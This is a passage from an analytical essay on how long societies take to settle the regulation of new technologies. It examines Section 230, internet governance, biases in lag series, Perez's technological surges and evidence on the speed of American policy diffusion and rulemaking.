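| Common protocols (1983) | 13 | 15 | 33 | 39 | more than 43 |
| Public web (1991) | 5 | 7 | 25 | 31 | more than 35 |
| Commercial opening (1995) | 1 | 3 | 21 | 27 | more than 31 |

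The shortest completed lag is one year and the longest is 53. As a starting point for measuring the lag, the public web is the nearest equivalent to Edison's power stations, although a few companies had sold internet access since about 1989. About half of American adults were online by 2000, so counting from mass use instead gives Section 230, enacted in 1996, a lag of minus four years.

### How Section 230 works

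The dispute that led to Section 230 began on Prodigy, a dial-up online service, and had little to do with the web. In 1994 an anonymous user posted a message there accusing the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud, and the firm sued Prodigy for defamation. A New York court held in 1995 that Prodigy was a publisher of the message because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts*, it controlled its boards, using screening software and volunteers who removed messages that broke its guidelines. Another court had cleared the rival service CompuServe in 1991 because it did not review what appeared on its forums. A company could therefore face less legal risk if it left everything up than if it tried to remove the worst messages.

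Two members of the House, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 to undo the Prodigy ruling. President Clinton signed it on 8 February 1996 (Internet Society, *30 Years of Section 230*, 2026), less than nine months after the ruling. But the lag is 17 years if counted from 1979, when home users could first join CompuServe.

The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) describes the section's two main parts. The first forbids courts to treat an online service, or one of its users, as the "publisher or speaker" of information someone else provided. The second protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers objectionable. Under the first part, if a customer posts a false claim that a restaurant poisoned people, the restaurant can sue the customer but not the website that hosts the post. If an employee of the website wrote the claim as part of the job, the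 restaurant can sue the website too, because the website provided the information.

Courts have read the first part broadly. In 1995 somebody posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received death threats and sued the company for removing the messages too slowly. A federal appeals court held in 1997 that Section 230 barred the claim, because deciding whether to publish or withdraw something is what a publisher does. A service therefore keeps its protection even after a victim complains. The protection does not cover federal crimes, copyright and other intellectual property, communications privacy or, since 2018, certain claims about sex trafficking.

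### Why a shield can be a settlement

Section 230 mostly requires courts to dismiss lawsuits, but it is still a way of governing, because it determines who bears the loss when a post does harm. It makes the author responsible, leaves the company to decide what stays up, and overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Wyden still defends it on these grounds, saying in KLCC's *Wyden remains in support of Section 230* (2026) that "the individual is responsible for what they post". In practice the victim often bears the loss, because the author is anonymous or has no money.

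Congress had limited liability before to settle a dispute over a technology. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the damages from a reactor accident at $560 million, because private companies would not build nuclear power stations if one accident could bankrupt them. Unlike Section 230, that Act also guaranteed victims compensation up to the cap, through insurance and a government fund.

Section 230 passed the 25-year test in 2021. Congress has amended it only twice, in 1998 to make services tell customers about parental controls and in 2018 to add the exception for sex trafficking. Other parts of the Communications Decency Act restricted content directly by making it a crime to expose children to indecent material online, and the Supreme Court struck down two of these provisions after 16 months.

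### A lasting choice or a postponement

Supporters of the law say Congress understood what it was doing. The law professor Eric Goldman called the law "an insightful strategic play, not just a happy accident" in the Daily Journal's *The law that built the internet and continues to test the courts*, and said that without it the internet might have come to resemble cable television. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for free expression online, also credits Congress with foresight in *Weakening Section 230 Would Chill Online Speech* (2026). Both have defended the law for years, but the record from the time supports them. The statute's stated aims include the free development of the internet and removing the legal risk for companies that block harmful material. In the House debate of August 1995, Wyden contrasted this approach with the Senate's plan to have the government define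 indecency.

Congress could not have known how much this approach would come to cover. In 1995 about one American adult in seven used the internet, and no company chose what hundreds of millions of people saw each day. In 2019 appeals judge Robert Katzmann wrote that courts had extended the immunity to activities "undreamt of in 1996", and a year later Supreme Court Justice Clarence Thomas argued that courts had gone well beyond the text. If this broad reading is the real settlement, the 1997 ruling is as good an end date as the Act, and the lag from the public web is six years.

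The argument that Congress only postponed the hard questions rests on later events. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2019 that platforms had largely escaped outside regulation, partly because of the immunity, which left "a mostly self-policing industry". *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (Kulothungan, Mohan and Gupta, 2025) credits the light regulation of the 1990s with rapid growth and innovation, but also links it to concentrated markets and disputes over moderation. Fraud and poor security later required separate rules.

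Three European laws address the questions that remained. The GDPR covers privacy, although many of its principles were already in the 1995 directive it replaced. The Digital Services Act covers speech. It requires platforms to explain their removals to users, and the largest must also assess and reduce the risks their services create. A companion law, the Digital Markets Act, addresses market power by restricting how the largest companies may treat rivals and business customers. All three are too recent for the 25-year test, which the GDPR cannot pass until 2041 and the other two until 2047.

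But the Digital Services Act kept the European Union's liability shield, which since 2000 has protected hosts that do not know about illegal material or that remove it quickly once they do. This shield is narrower than the American one, since it would probably not have protected America Online after Zeran complained. Measured from the start of the public web, the lag is nine years if the shield is the core of the European settlement and 31 years if the newer duties are.

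Both cases are partly right because they concern different questions. Congress made a deliberate and durable choice about who is liable for users' posts. It did not decide how companies may use personal data or how large they may grow, and Section 230 was never meant to settle those questions. The five-year figure therefore fairly measures the lag for one part of internet law, much as the ten years to Britain's first railway inspectors measured it for one part of railway law.

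### The state of Section 230 in 2026

Some senators now want to repeal the part that Congress did settle. The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), whose first ten sponsors were five Republicans and five Democrats, would repeal Section 230. Senator Dick Durbin's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025) explains that the repeal is meant to let people harmed online sue, and that it would take effect two years after enactment. The bill went to committee in December 2025. Members of Congress have introduced dozens of less drastic proposals since 2019, but Congress enacted none of them in the five years to early 2024, the period the Congressional Research Service reviewed.

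The courts have changed the law's effect more than Congress has. More than 3,000 lawsuits accuse Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat of designing their products to addict young people. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, ruled that Meta could not appeal before trial against a refusal to dismiss such claims. According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the court said that it had no jurisdiction yet, because Section 230 is a defence against liability and does not give immunity from being sued. Meta can still raise the defence at trial and appeal afterwards, so *Meta, other companies must face thousands of lawsuits* (Mion, 2026) overstates the ruling by reporting it as a rejection of the companies' Section 230 defence.

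Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that Section 230's main value was that it ended weak cases early, before a website had spent much on lawyers. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, adds that Meta can afford a long case but small services cannot, so they will delete users' posts instead. Techdirt and Cope both oppose the ruling, but their argument about cost is sound, because a defence that succeeds only after years in court offers little protection to a website run by three people.

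The law professor Jess Miers had gone further in February, telling a symposium covered by SiliconANGLE (2026) that "the spirit of Section 230 is dead". Later rulings suggest otherwise. In *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), decided on 3 November, a woman argued that Instagram had failed to ban sex traffickers and that its algorithms had connected them with vulnerable people. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the trafficking claim under either argument, but revived another part of the case. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban* reports that days earlier the same court had used Section 230 to protect Meta from a Canadian news site whose account Meta had cancelled.

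Section 230 therefore still meets the definition of a settlement. Plaintiffs base their claims on product design largely because they know a claim about hosting would fail, so even the law's opponents argue within its framework. If Congress repealed Section 230, it would be a durable settlement that ended, like the Interstate Commerce Commission.

Online child protection is much less settled. The House has passed a package of bills that several senators call "toothless", and in August a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. In October Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to speed the Kids Online Safety Act through the Senate. *Rand Paul Blocks Bipartisan Senate Push to Fast-Track Federal Online Censorship Legislation* (Charles, 2026) describes this from the perspective of the bill's opponents.

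### Rules without a statute

The internet's technical rules come mostly from private bodies. The Internet Engineering Task Force, open to anyone, writes the protocols for moving data, and the World Wide Web Consortium writes standards for web pages. In the task force, the chair of a working group judges, without counting votes, whether the group has reached "rough consensus", which means that it has dealt with the serious objections even if some members still disagree. Nobody fines a company that ignores a standard, but its equipment may be unable to exchange data with everyone else's. American railways adopted a common gauge in 1886 to avoid the same kind of incompatibility.

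Addresses need more central control, because two websites cannot share a name. ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, coordinates the root zone, the master list of the servers that handle endings such as .com and .uk. ICANN's power comes from contracts. A company that sells .com names must be accredited by ICANN and make its customers accept a procedure for trademark complaints. If a panel finds that somebody registered a famous brand's name in bad faith, the seller transfers the name to the brand's owner, unless that person goes to court.

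Before ICANN, much of this authority rested on the reputation of one engineer, Jon Postel, who assigned addresses under US government contracts. In January 1998 Postel asked eight operators of root servers, the machines that distribute the master list, to copy it from his computer instead of the official source, and they did. The White House objected, and he reversed the change within days, calling it a test. The episode showed that control of the list depended on the operators' consent, and that the US government would not let an engineer transfer that control on his own.

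ICANN took over later that year under an agreement with the US Department of Commerce, which kept the power to approve changes to the root zone until October 2016. Other governments had long objected to one country holding that power. The settlement dates from 1998 if it required only a coordinating body, and from 2016 if it also required independence from the US government. The earlier date is better for measuring the lag, because the contracts and the root zone worked much the same before and after 2016. ICANN has lasted 28 years, so it passes the 25-year test.

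Private bodies as well as states can make a settlement, but private rules work best where nearly everyone gains by following the same ones. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, accepts that ICANN may be a model of open decision-making, but notes that it handles an exceptionally narrow and easily defined class of disputes. The openness that Chesterman's sources praise also helped companies build tools for surveillance and for selling people's attention. Technical standards give a company no reason to collect less data if collecting more is profitable, so privacy rules need someone who can enforce them.

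States are also still involved in private governance. Courts enforce ICANN's contracts, and in 2020 ICANN refused to approve the sale of the .org registry to an investment firm after California's attorney general urged it to reject the deal. The Stationers' Company, a private guild, likewise governed English printing under a royal charter.

### Right-censoring

Whether the internet as a whole has reached a settlement depends on how many questions the settlement must cover. If it must cover speech, privacy and market power as well as liability and addresses, the internet is still unsettled, at least in the United States, so the lag has no end date yet.

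On that broader view the lag is right-censored, like the one for strategic nuclear arsenals, so historians can give only a minimum for it. Medical studies have the same problem. If doctors follow patients for five years after an operation, they don't know how much longer the patients still alive at the end will live. Recording exactly five years for these patients would make the operation look deadlier than it is. Leaving them out would too, because they are the ones who live longest.

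The broader settlement was still unfinished in December 2026, more than 35 years after the web became public, so the correct entry for its lag is "more than 35" years. An entry of 5 years treats the date when Congress settled the first major question as the date when it settled all of them.

Print was once in the same position. An observer in 1485 might have taken the Archbishop of Mainz's edict as the settlement and recorded a lag of 35 years, because the guild, the copyright act and the Berne Convention did not yet exist.

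## Whether the six cases show a trend

In the familiar series, the lag falls at every step, from 260 years for print to 5 for the internet. The table compares this series with two other codings, where a coding is one choice of start and end dates applied to all the technologies. One counts from first public use to the first response, and the other to the first international settlement.

| Technology | Familiar series | First response after first public use | International settlement |
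|---|---|---|---|
| Print | 260 (1450–1710) | about 30 (1455–1485) | 436 (1450–1886) |
| Railways | 57 (1830–1887) | 10 (1830–1840) | 60 (1830–1890) |
| Electricity | 53 (1882–1935) | 0 (1882) | none |
| Radio | 31 (1896–1927) | 7 (1920–1927) | 10 (1896–1906) |
| Nuclear energy | 19 (1938–1957) | 1 (1945–1946) | 19 or 32 (1938 to 1957 or 1970) |
| Internet | 5 (1991–1996) | 5 (1991–1996) | more than 35 (1991 onwards) |

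The familiar series mixes codings, because its starts and ends are different kinds of events. In the second coding, print starts in about 1455, when Gutenberg was selling his Bible, and ends with the Archbishop of Mainz's edict. In the third, the railway entry is a convention on rail freight that continental European states signed in Berne in 1890. Electricity has no comparable treaty, because most countries long produced nearly all their own power.

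The 7-year lag for radio is the weakest entry. It runs from the start of public broadcasting to the American act of 1927, but Britain had licensed wireless operators since 1904, four years after Marconi began selling his service to ships.

### Rank correlation

A rank correlation measures how closely one ordering follows another. It is 1 when the two orderings are the same, −1 when they are exactly opposite, and near 0 when they are unrelated. It uses only the order of the numbers, so print cannot dominate the result just because 260 is so much larger than the rest.

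To calculate it, number the technologies from 1 to 6 by start date, earliest first, and again by lag, shortest first. For each technology, take the difference between its two numbers and square it. Then add the squares, multiply the total by 6, divide by 210 and subtract the result from 1. (For *n* cases, the divisor is *n*³ − *n*.)

In the familiar series, print has the earliest start and the longest lag, so its ranks are 1 and 6 and its squared difference is 25. The squared differences for the six cases are 25, 9, 1, 1, 9 and 25, which add up to 70. Six times 70 is 420, and 420 divided by 210 is 2. Subtracting 2 from 1 gives a rank correlation of −1, the strongest possible downward trend.

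Ranked from shortest to longest, the lags to first response are 6, 5, 1, 4, 2 and 3 in order of start date. The squared differences between these ranks and the date order are 25, 9, 4, 0, 9 and 9, which total 56 and give a rank correlation of −0.6. Six lags in random order would produce a correlation at least this low about 12 per cent of the time. Without print, the correlation is −0.3, and five lags in random order would produce one at least that low about a third of the time. Replacing radio's 7 years with the 4 years to the British act weakens the two correlations to about −0.5 and −0.1.

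The third coding has only five cases, and one of them, the internet, has no settlement yet. With the internet's lag at just over 35 years, the correlation is −0.6. If there is still no settlement in 2051, the internet's lag will overtake that of railways and the correlation will weaken to −0.3. Without print, the correlation today is −0.2. The last three lags in this column rise, from 10 years for radio to 19 or 32 for nuclear energy and more than 35 for the internet.

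### Dates chosen after the fact

Six different lags can be arranged in 720 orders, and only in the familiar one is each lag shorter than the one before. The chance of getting that order by luck is therefore 1 in 720. That would be strong evidence of a trend if somebody had fixed the rules for choosing dates before looking at the lags, but it is no evidence if the dates were chosen because they made a good story.

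The tables in the earlier sections contain 8 possible lags for print, 10 for railways, 20 for electricity, 10 for radio, 14 for nuclear energy (leaving out the failed Baruch Plan) and 16 completed lags for the internet. Choosing one lag for each case gives about 3.6 million possible series. Many of these would make no sense, since some of the lags are negative. But if only one series in 720 fell at every step, there would still be about 5,000 shrinking series to choose from.

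The same tables also contain a rising series of lags. The lag was 10 years for railways (Britain's act of 1840), 25 for electricity (the state utility laws of 1907), 31 for radio (the act of 1927) and 32 for nuclear energy (the Non-Proliferation Treaty). The United States has gone more than 35 years without settling privacy or market power on the internet. Each date is defensible, and anyone shown only this series might conclude that societies were getting slower.

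A person who already believes that the lag is shrinking will naturally think of 1710 for print and 1996 for the internet, and will have no reason to try other dates, so the choice need not be dishonest.

### Biases in the list itself

Fixing the dates in advance would solve only part of the problem, because a list of settled technologies tends to show shorter lags for more recent ones even when lags in general have not shrunk.

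One reason is selection. Somebody who needs six settlement dates will leave out technologies that are still unsettled. Selection can also happen within a technology, through the choice of which settlement to count. For example, if the entry for nuclear energy had to cover limits on strategic arsenals, the lag would be 88 years so far instead of 19.

Recent technologies also have not had time to show a long lag. As of 2026, the longest lag each technology could show is 576 years for print, 196 for railways, 144 for electricity, 130 for radio, 88 for nuclear energy and 35 for the internet. These limits fall only because each technology started later than the one before.

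A simple example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that in every period a quarter of technologies take 5 years to settle, a quarter take 20, a quarter take 50 and a quarter take 100, and that someone in 2026 lists only the settled ones. Technologies from 1830 have all settled, with an average lag of about 44 years. Among those from 1938, the ones that need 100 years are still unsettled, so the average of the rest is 25. Only the two fastest groups from 1991 have settled, and their average is 12.5. The average lag on the list falls by more than two thirds, even though societies settle technologies no faster than before.

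The third bias arises because people remember distant history mainly as a few large turning points, but recent history in detail. The familiar account of print includes the Statute of Anne but omits the edict of 1485 and the guild's charter of 1557. For the internet, it counts one section of a single act. If later generations remember only a global internet treaty signed in, say, 2060, the internet's lag will be measured as 69 years instead of 5.

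### Charts of ever shorter gaps

Critics have found similar faults in charts that show ever shorter gaps between the great events of history. The best-known charts are by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who argues that technical progress is accelerating towards a "singularity". The computer scientist Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re*, asked whether such trends were more than lines drawn through arbitrarily chosen milestones. According to Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), one of Kurzweil's charts stopped about 30 years before the present. When the magazine's writer extended it to 2005, the line implied a major invention about once a week.

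The physicist Modis (2012) made a similar calculation, in which the exponential pattern implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. His later count, in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025), is far lower. He grouped 128 milestones since the domestication of fire into 14 of the highest rank. The only one after the internet is the arrival of AI, which he dates to 2023, and he expects the next in about 2050. He combined several people's lists, and one from ChatGPT, to reduce the effect of personal choice. But he sorted the events into periods that are longer further back in time, so distant events merge more easily than recent ones.

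In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber finds an acceleration in the history of computing. About two centuries separated the first mechanical calculator of 1623 from Charles Babbage's design for a programmable computer. Another century passed before the first working computers and the theory behind them, and half a century more before the web. But he then asks whether this pattern is a by-product of how people allocate memory to the past.

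A related paper, *2006* (2007), suggests that history books may give equal space to periods that get exponentially longer the further back they are. A book might have one chapter on the last 25 years, one on the 50 years before that, one on the previous 100 and one on the previous 200. If each chapter has one headline event, events will seem to come about twice as fast in each more recent chapter, whatever really happened. A blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), likewise argues that the pattern arises automatically when people anchor a timeline to the present day.

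These criticisms apply only partly to settlement lags. A milestone chart measures the gap between one event and the next, whereas a settlement lag is the time between two events in the history of the same technology. Uneven memory can therefore create the fall only indirectly, by making people pick a late settlement for an old technology and an early one for a new technology.

### Technologies the series leaves out

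Six technologies are a small sample, and it leaves out some obvious cases. Steamboats took 45 years to reach the American inspection law of 1852, 12 years less than the usual figure for railways, which came later. Cars took 17 years from Benz's patent to Britain's act of 1903, less than radio or nuclear energy. Aviation took 23 years from the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 to the US Air Commerce Act of 1926, which introduced federal pilot licences and aircraft inspections.

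These three additions break the perfect order, but the lags still generally get shorter, with a correlation of about −0.85. Adding two chemical products, leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), weakens the correlation to about −0.6. American drivers could buy leaded petrol from 1923, and the federal government ordered its gradual removal in 1973, 50 years later. Manufacturers began selling CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, in about 1930, and governments agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, 57 years later. Anyone who adds cases can choose them to suit a conclusion, as could whoever compiled the original list.

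The fall in the time to a first response is slightly clearer with three more cases. Alabama regulated steamboats 19 years after Fulton's first service. Britain set a speed limit for cars eight years after Benz began selling them, and passed its first law on flying in 1911, three years after the Wrights began flying in public. With these included, the correlation is about −0.7.

But nearly all of that fall comes from the three oldest technologies. Print took about 30 years, steamboats 19 and railways 10. From electricity onwards the lags are 0, 8, 3, 7, 1 and 5 years, and their correlation with time is about 0.1. First responses probably came sooner after 1880 than before, but there is no sign that they have sped up further since.

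The lag before international settlement shows no downward trend after the early railways. The first public telegraph line in the United States opened in 1844, and European states founded the International Telegraph Union 21 years later, in 1865. Cars took 23 years to reach a convention on international motor traffic, in 1909. Aviation took 16 years, from the first flight to the Paris convention of 1919. Radio had the shortest lag of the group, at 10 years, and the two later technologies in the table both took longer.

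The best evidence for a shrinking lag comes from a single legislature, the US Congress. It passed the first durable federal law on railways 57 years after their first public use. The lag was 53 years for electricity, 27 for radio, 1 for nuclear energy and 5 for the internet. The correlation between the date of first use and the length of the lag is −0.9, and five lags in random order would produce a correlation at least that negative only about 4 per cent of the time. The correlation remains close to −0.8 after adding steamboats (45 years), airlines (12 years from the first scheduled service in 1914) and cars (70 years from 1896, when Americans could first buy them, to the first federal safety law in 1966).

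This pattern is harder to dismiss than the familiar series because the same body made all the laws. Still, part of the fall in lags reflects a shift of regulation from the states to Washington. Rhode Island had a railway commission after 9 years and Massachusetts regulated electricity after 5, so some Americans had rules long before Congress acted. This list also has the problem that long lags have had less time to appear for recent technologies. For example, Congress has not yet passed a general law on online privacy. If it passed one in 2030, the lag would be 39 years.

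### Perez's five surges

The economist Carlota Perez has a rival series that covers much of the same history. *From long waves to great surges* (Perez, 2015) describes five technological revolutions since 1771, each of which began with an innovation that showed investors a new source of profit. Perez calls the spread of each revolution through the economy and society a great surge of development. The five surges began 50 years apart on average.

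In the first half of a surge, which she calls installation, financiers invest heavily in the new technology, old industries lose jobs, inequality grows and a speculative bubble forms. The bubble bursts and a recession usually follows. At this turning point, governments can change the rules for businesses and banks. If they succeed, the second half, deployment, brings a "golden age" in which many more people benefit.

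In the fourth surge, for example, Ford introduced the Model T in 1908 and the stock market crashed in 1929. Governments then regulated finance and expanded welfare, and the long post-war boom followed. Perez argues that this happened because the new economy no longer matched institutions built for the old one, an idea close to Ogburn's cultural lag. But in her theory, unlike the simplest version of his, governments have a choice about the direction a technology takes.

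In her scheme, the closest thing to a settlement lag is the time from the start of a surge to the end of its turning point. The table gives that interval and the time until the next surge, both calculated from her dates.

| Start | Opening event | Turning point | Years to end of turning point | Years to next surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1771 | Arkwright's cotton mill | 1793–97 | 26 | 58 |
| 1829 | *Rocket* steam locomotive | 1848–50 | 21 | 46 |
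| 1875 | Carnegie's steel plant | 1890–95 | 20 | 33 |
| 1908 | Ford's Model T | 1929–33 in Europe, 1929–43 in the US | 25 or 35 | 63 |
| 1971 | Intel's microprocessor | 2000–03, then 2008 onwards | more than 55 | more than 55 |

Neither interval shrinks over the whole period. The rank correlation for the time to the end of the turning point is 0.3 using the European date for the fourth surge and 0.6 using the American one, so later surges tended to have longer lags. Ending the fifth turning point in 2003 instead, after 32 years, would not make the correlation negative.

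The gaps between surges show the risk of extrapolation. An observer in 1908 who knew Perez's dates would have seen gaps of 58, 46 and 33 years and might have expected the next revolution in about 20 years, but it came after 63.

Perez thinks the present surge is unusually slow. In an interview with Lebdioui (2025), *A Conversation with Carlota Perez*, she said that both its installation period and its turning point had lasted longer than in any earlier surge. *The Social Shaping of Technological Revolutions*, which describes her current book project, lists the reason for the delay among the questions she still hopes to answer.

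### How far her dates can be trusted

An advantage of Perez's series is that she did not choose the dates to show whether lags were shrinking. But she was looking for a recurring pattern, which may have encouraged her to find surges of similar length. She admits that the dating is "inevitably fuzzy" and says that the regularity lies in the type of process rather than in how long it takes. In *Technological Revolutions* (2022), Perez and Murray Leach moved the first turning point four years later, to 1797–1801, which lengthens the first lag from 26 years to 30 but leaves the rank correlation unchanged.

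The small number of surges is a more serious problem. In a generally admiring review of her 2002 book, *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, Roehner (2003) warned that a theory with more than five adjustable parts cannot be tested on five cases, because it could be made to fit almost anything. He also noted that most of her tables were descriptive rather than numerical, and suggested adding revolutions within single industries, such as nylon, plastics and jet airliners, to get more observations. The same objection applies to the familiar series of six technologies, which has only one more case.

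Other scholars divide the period differently. The historian David Landes counts three industrial revolutions, while Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who study digital technology, count two machine ages, divided at about 2000. Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, counts four revolutions, beginning in 1784, 1870, 1969 and roughly 2016, when his book appeared. The gaps between them are 86, 99 and about 47 years, and the last could suggest acceleration. Perez and Murray Leach, who compare several of these schemes, hold that they cannot be judged correct or incorrect because each answers a different question. That is a fair defence of using several schemes, but it also means that no single one can establish a trend.

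Economists have long argued about whether economic growth moves in regular waves of about half a century. Simon Kuznets objected in 1940 that Joseph Schumpeter, on whose work Perez builds, had not proved that the waves existed. Louçã (2019), in *As Time Went By*, reviews later statistical tests and finds that their results conflict, even when researchers use the same method. Perez avoids much of this dispute because she follows the spread of technologies rather than the growth of output. One of her reasons for doing so was that the older scheme placed the boom of the 1920s in a downswing. But without a measure such as output, it is harder for others to check when a surge begins and ends.

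Louçã, who wrote a book on these waves with Perez's longtime collaborator Christopher Freeman, also disagrees with her about the present. He thinks the world is still in the declining half of a fourth wave, which began in the 1940s and turned down in 1973–75. In his view, computers and flexible production have been available since the 1980s, but the matching institutions have been slow to form because they require contested changes in work, finance and the balance of power between countries. He calls this the longest such decline on record. Although he and Perez date the present period differently, both conclude that institutions are taking longer to adapt now than in any earlier wave or surge.

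## Whether institutions act faster than they used to

Six technologies are too few to show whether legislatures and regulators have become quicker. Political scientists have dated thousands of decisions by American states, federal agencies and the European Union, and these provide a better test. Most of the decisions have nothing to do with new technology. The data measure how fast governments act after one of them has proposed or adopted a policy, not after a technical breakthrough.

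### How laws spread among American states

Policy diffusion is the spread of a law from the first government that adopts it to others. *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States* (Walker, 1969) records the years in which states adopted 88 programmes, from highway departments to civil rights laws. It covers only programmes that at least twenty states had enacted before 1965. The table gives the average number of years these programmes took to spread.

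| Years taken to reach | 1870–1899 | 1900–1929 | 1930–1966 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state that adopted | 52.3 | 39.6 | 25.6 |
| The first twenty states | 22.9 | 20.0 | 18.4 |

The time to reach every adopting state fell by half, but the time to reach the first twenty fell by only a fifth. Walker concluded that pioneers such as New York and Massachusetts had been about as quick early in the century as they were in the 1960s, and that mainly the slower states had sped up. He credited federal grants, which rewarded states for acting, and the growing professionalism of state government.

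Some of the fall comes from including laws that are still spreading. Suppose that every law spreads to one more state each year. A law that began in 1900 reaches the last of 48 states in 1947, after 47 years. A law that began in 1940 has reached only 27 states by 1966, so if measured then, its spread seems to have taken 26 years. The newer law looks almost twice as fast, although both spread at the same speed. State lotteries are a real example. Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, note that a well-known study followed them from 1964 to 1986, when 27 states had one. By 2013 the total was 44, so the spread had lasted 49 years instead of 22.

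Walker knew about this problem and thought it explained only a small part of the difference between his two measures. Counting to the twentieth state avoids it, since both imaginary laws take 19 years to get there. But his rule for choosing programmes introduces a similar bias. A programme that reached its tenth state in 1955 entered the study only if ten more states adopted it within a decade, whereas one that reached its tenth state in 1885 could take eight decades. Selection alone could account for the modest fall from 22.9 years to 18.4.

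*State Policy Innovativeness Revisited* (Boehmke and Skinner 2012) uses a better measure. It divides the number of adoptions by the number of chances to adopt, counting one chance for each year that a state starts without a given law. This includes states that have not yet acted, so a law that is still spreading no longer appears to have spread quickly. Across 137 policies, the rate rose from 4.2 per cent a year in 1912–58 to 4.6 per cent in 1959–2009. Half the states would adopt a typical law within about 16 years at the earlier rate and about 15 at the later one.

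They also traced the rate back to 1804, using fewer policies for the early decades. It rose by about a quarter of a percentage point every 20 years, but it repeatedly doubled and then halved, so anyone who compared a trough with the next peak would find a dramatic acceleration. The rate peaked before the Civil War, in the Progressive Era, during the recovery from the Depression and in the mid-1960s, and another wave began in the 1980s.

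The strongest evidence of a recent acceleration comes from *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025), which covers 602 laws from the 1950s to the 2010s. The chance that a state would adopt a given law in a given year rose from about 3 per cent to 5 per cent. At those rates, half the states would adopt a law in 14 years instead of 23. To compare old and new laws fairly, the paper also counts how many states had adopted each law by its tenth year. Since 2000, more laws have reached between 11 and 20 states by then, and fewer have stayed below ten. The share that reached more than 20 has not changed.

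Selection may still exaggerate the rise in the yearly rate, because that estimate leaves out laws that fewer than five states adopted. A law from 1960 had 60 years to reach five states before the data ended, but one from 2010 had only ten, so slow-spreading laws are more likely to be left out if they are recent.

Laws now spread faster between states because of party politics. Until the 1990s, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a law was whether nearby states had done so. Since 2000 it has been whether states controlled by the same party have done so. When a party gained the governorship and both houses of a state's legislature, the state became more likely to pass laws that the party favoured, but no more likely to pass bipartisan ones. Mallinson and Jansa warn that early adopters can make a law look more ideological than it turns out to be, as happened with medical marijuana.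 But when DellaVigna and Kim compared only the first ten states to adopt each law, recent laws still clustered more by politics than older ones.

Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, shows how state adoption has become more partisan. Twenty-six states joined within a year of its start in 1966, and nearly all joined within four years, with no pattern by party. Its expansion under the Affordable Care Act of 2010 split the states along party lines, although the federal government paid at least 90 per cent of the cost. A law that spreads quickly through one party's states and then stops is not a national settlement, because the other party has not accepted it. The faster adoption since 2000 is therefore weak evidence that societies settle disputes sooner.

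### Whether American rulemaking has slowed down

Legislatures leave many details to agencies. In the United States, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites public comment and then publishes a final rule with its reasons. Many administrative lawyers believe this process has "ossified", becoming so slow and expensive that agencies avoid it. They mainly blame the courts, which since the 1970s have been stricter about whether an agency properly considered the evidence. Agencies respond by compiling enormous records to defend each rule. The White House also reviews proposals, and Congress requires studies of their effects on small businesses, paperwork and the environment.

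Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, examined the rules that the Department of the Interior proposed between 1950 and 1990. After 1975 the department issued over 50 per cent more rules a year than before and still completed nearly nine in ten of its proposals, but it took longer to do so. The share of rules finished within 200 days of being proposed fell from about 80 per cent to about 40 per cent, and the share finished within a year fell from about 90 per cent to about 65 per cent. After 1975 the department needed two years to finish 90 per cent.

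Harder subjects explain part of the delay. The department's Fish and Wildlife Service finished almost all its ordinary rules within a year even after 1975, but it finished fewer than 60 per cent of its rules under the Endangered Species Act of 1973 that quickly. Those rules could require complex scientific evidence, and some were politically charged.

Yackee and Yackee studied all federal agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found little sign of ossification (*Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, 2010). Procedural requirements even seemed to speed up some rules, though perhaps not those that had already been pending for a long time. They later surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies and again concluded that fears of ossification may be exaggerated (*Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, 2025).

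The law professor Richard Pierce, who had long defended the ossification thesis, rejected the Interior Department test in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2014). He objected that the test measures time only from the proposal, when agencies have already spent years drafting a text that will survive in court. In studies that include the drafting, the total is six to eight years. He added that the thesis is about economically significant rules, those with an effect of at least $100 million a year, and that most of the department's rules were routine.

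Both objections are sound, but they show that major rules are slow today, not that they have become slower. To show a change, Pierce contrasts two cases. He credits the Steamboat Act of 1852 with reducing explosions within five years, whereas the federal highway safety agency took twenty years to issue a rule on a single well-known hazard. Two cases do not establish a trend, and steamboat boilers were already getting safer before the new inspectors started work.

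Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016) reports that major rules have been taking longer to complete. Those completed in 2015 took an average of 3.4 years and those completed in 2016 took 3.8, compared with an average of 2.4 years in data going back to 1996. Public Citizen, which campaigns for stronger regulation, blames added procedures. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), commenting on the same data, describes the causes as unclear, because difficult rules take longer and also attract more procedure.

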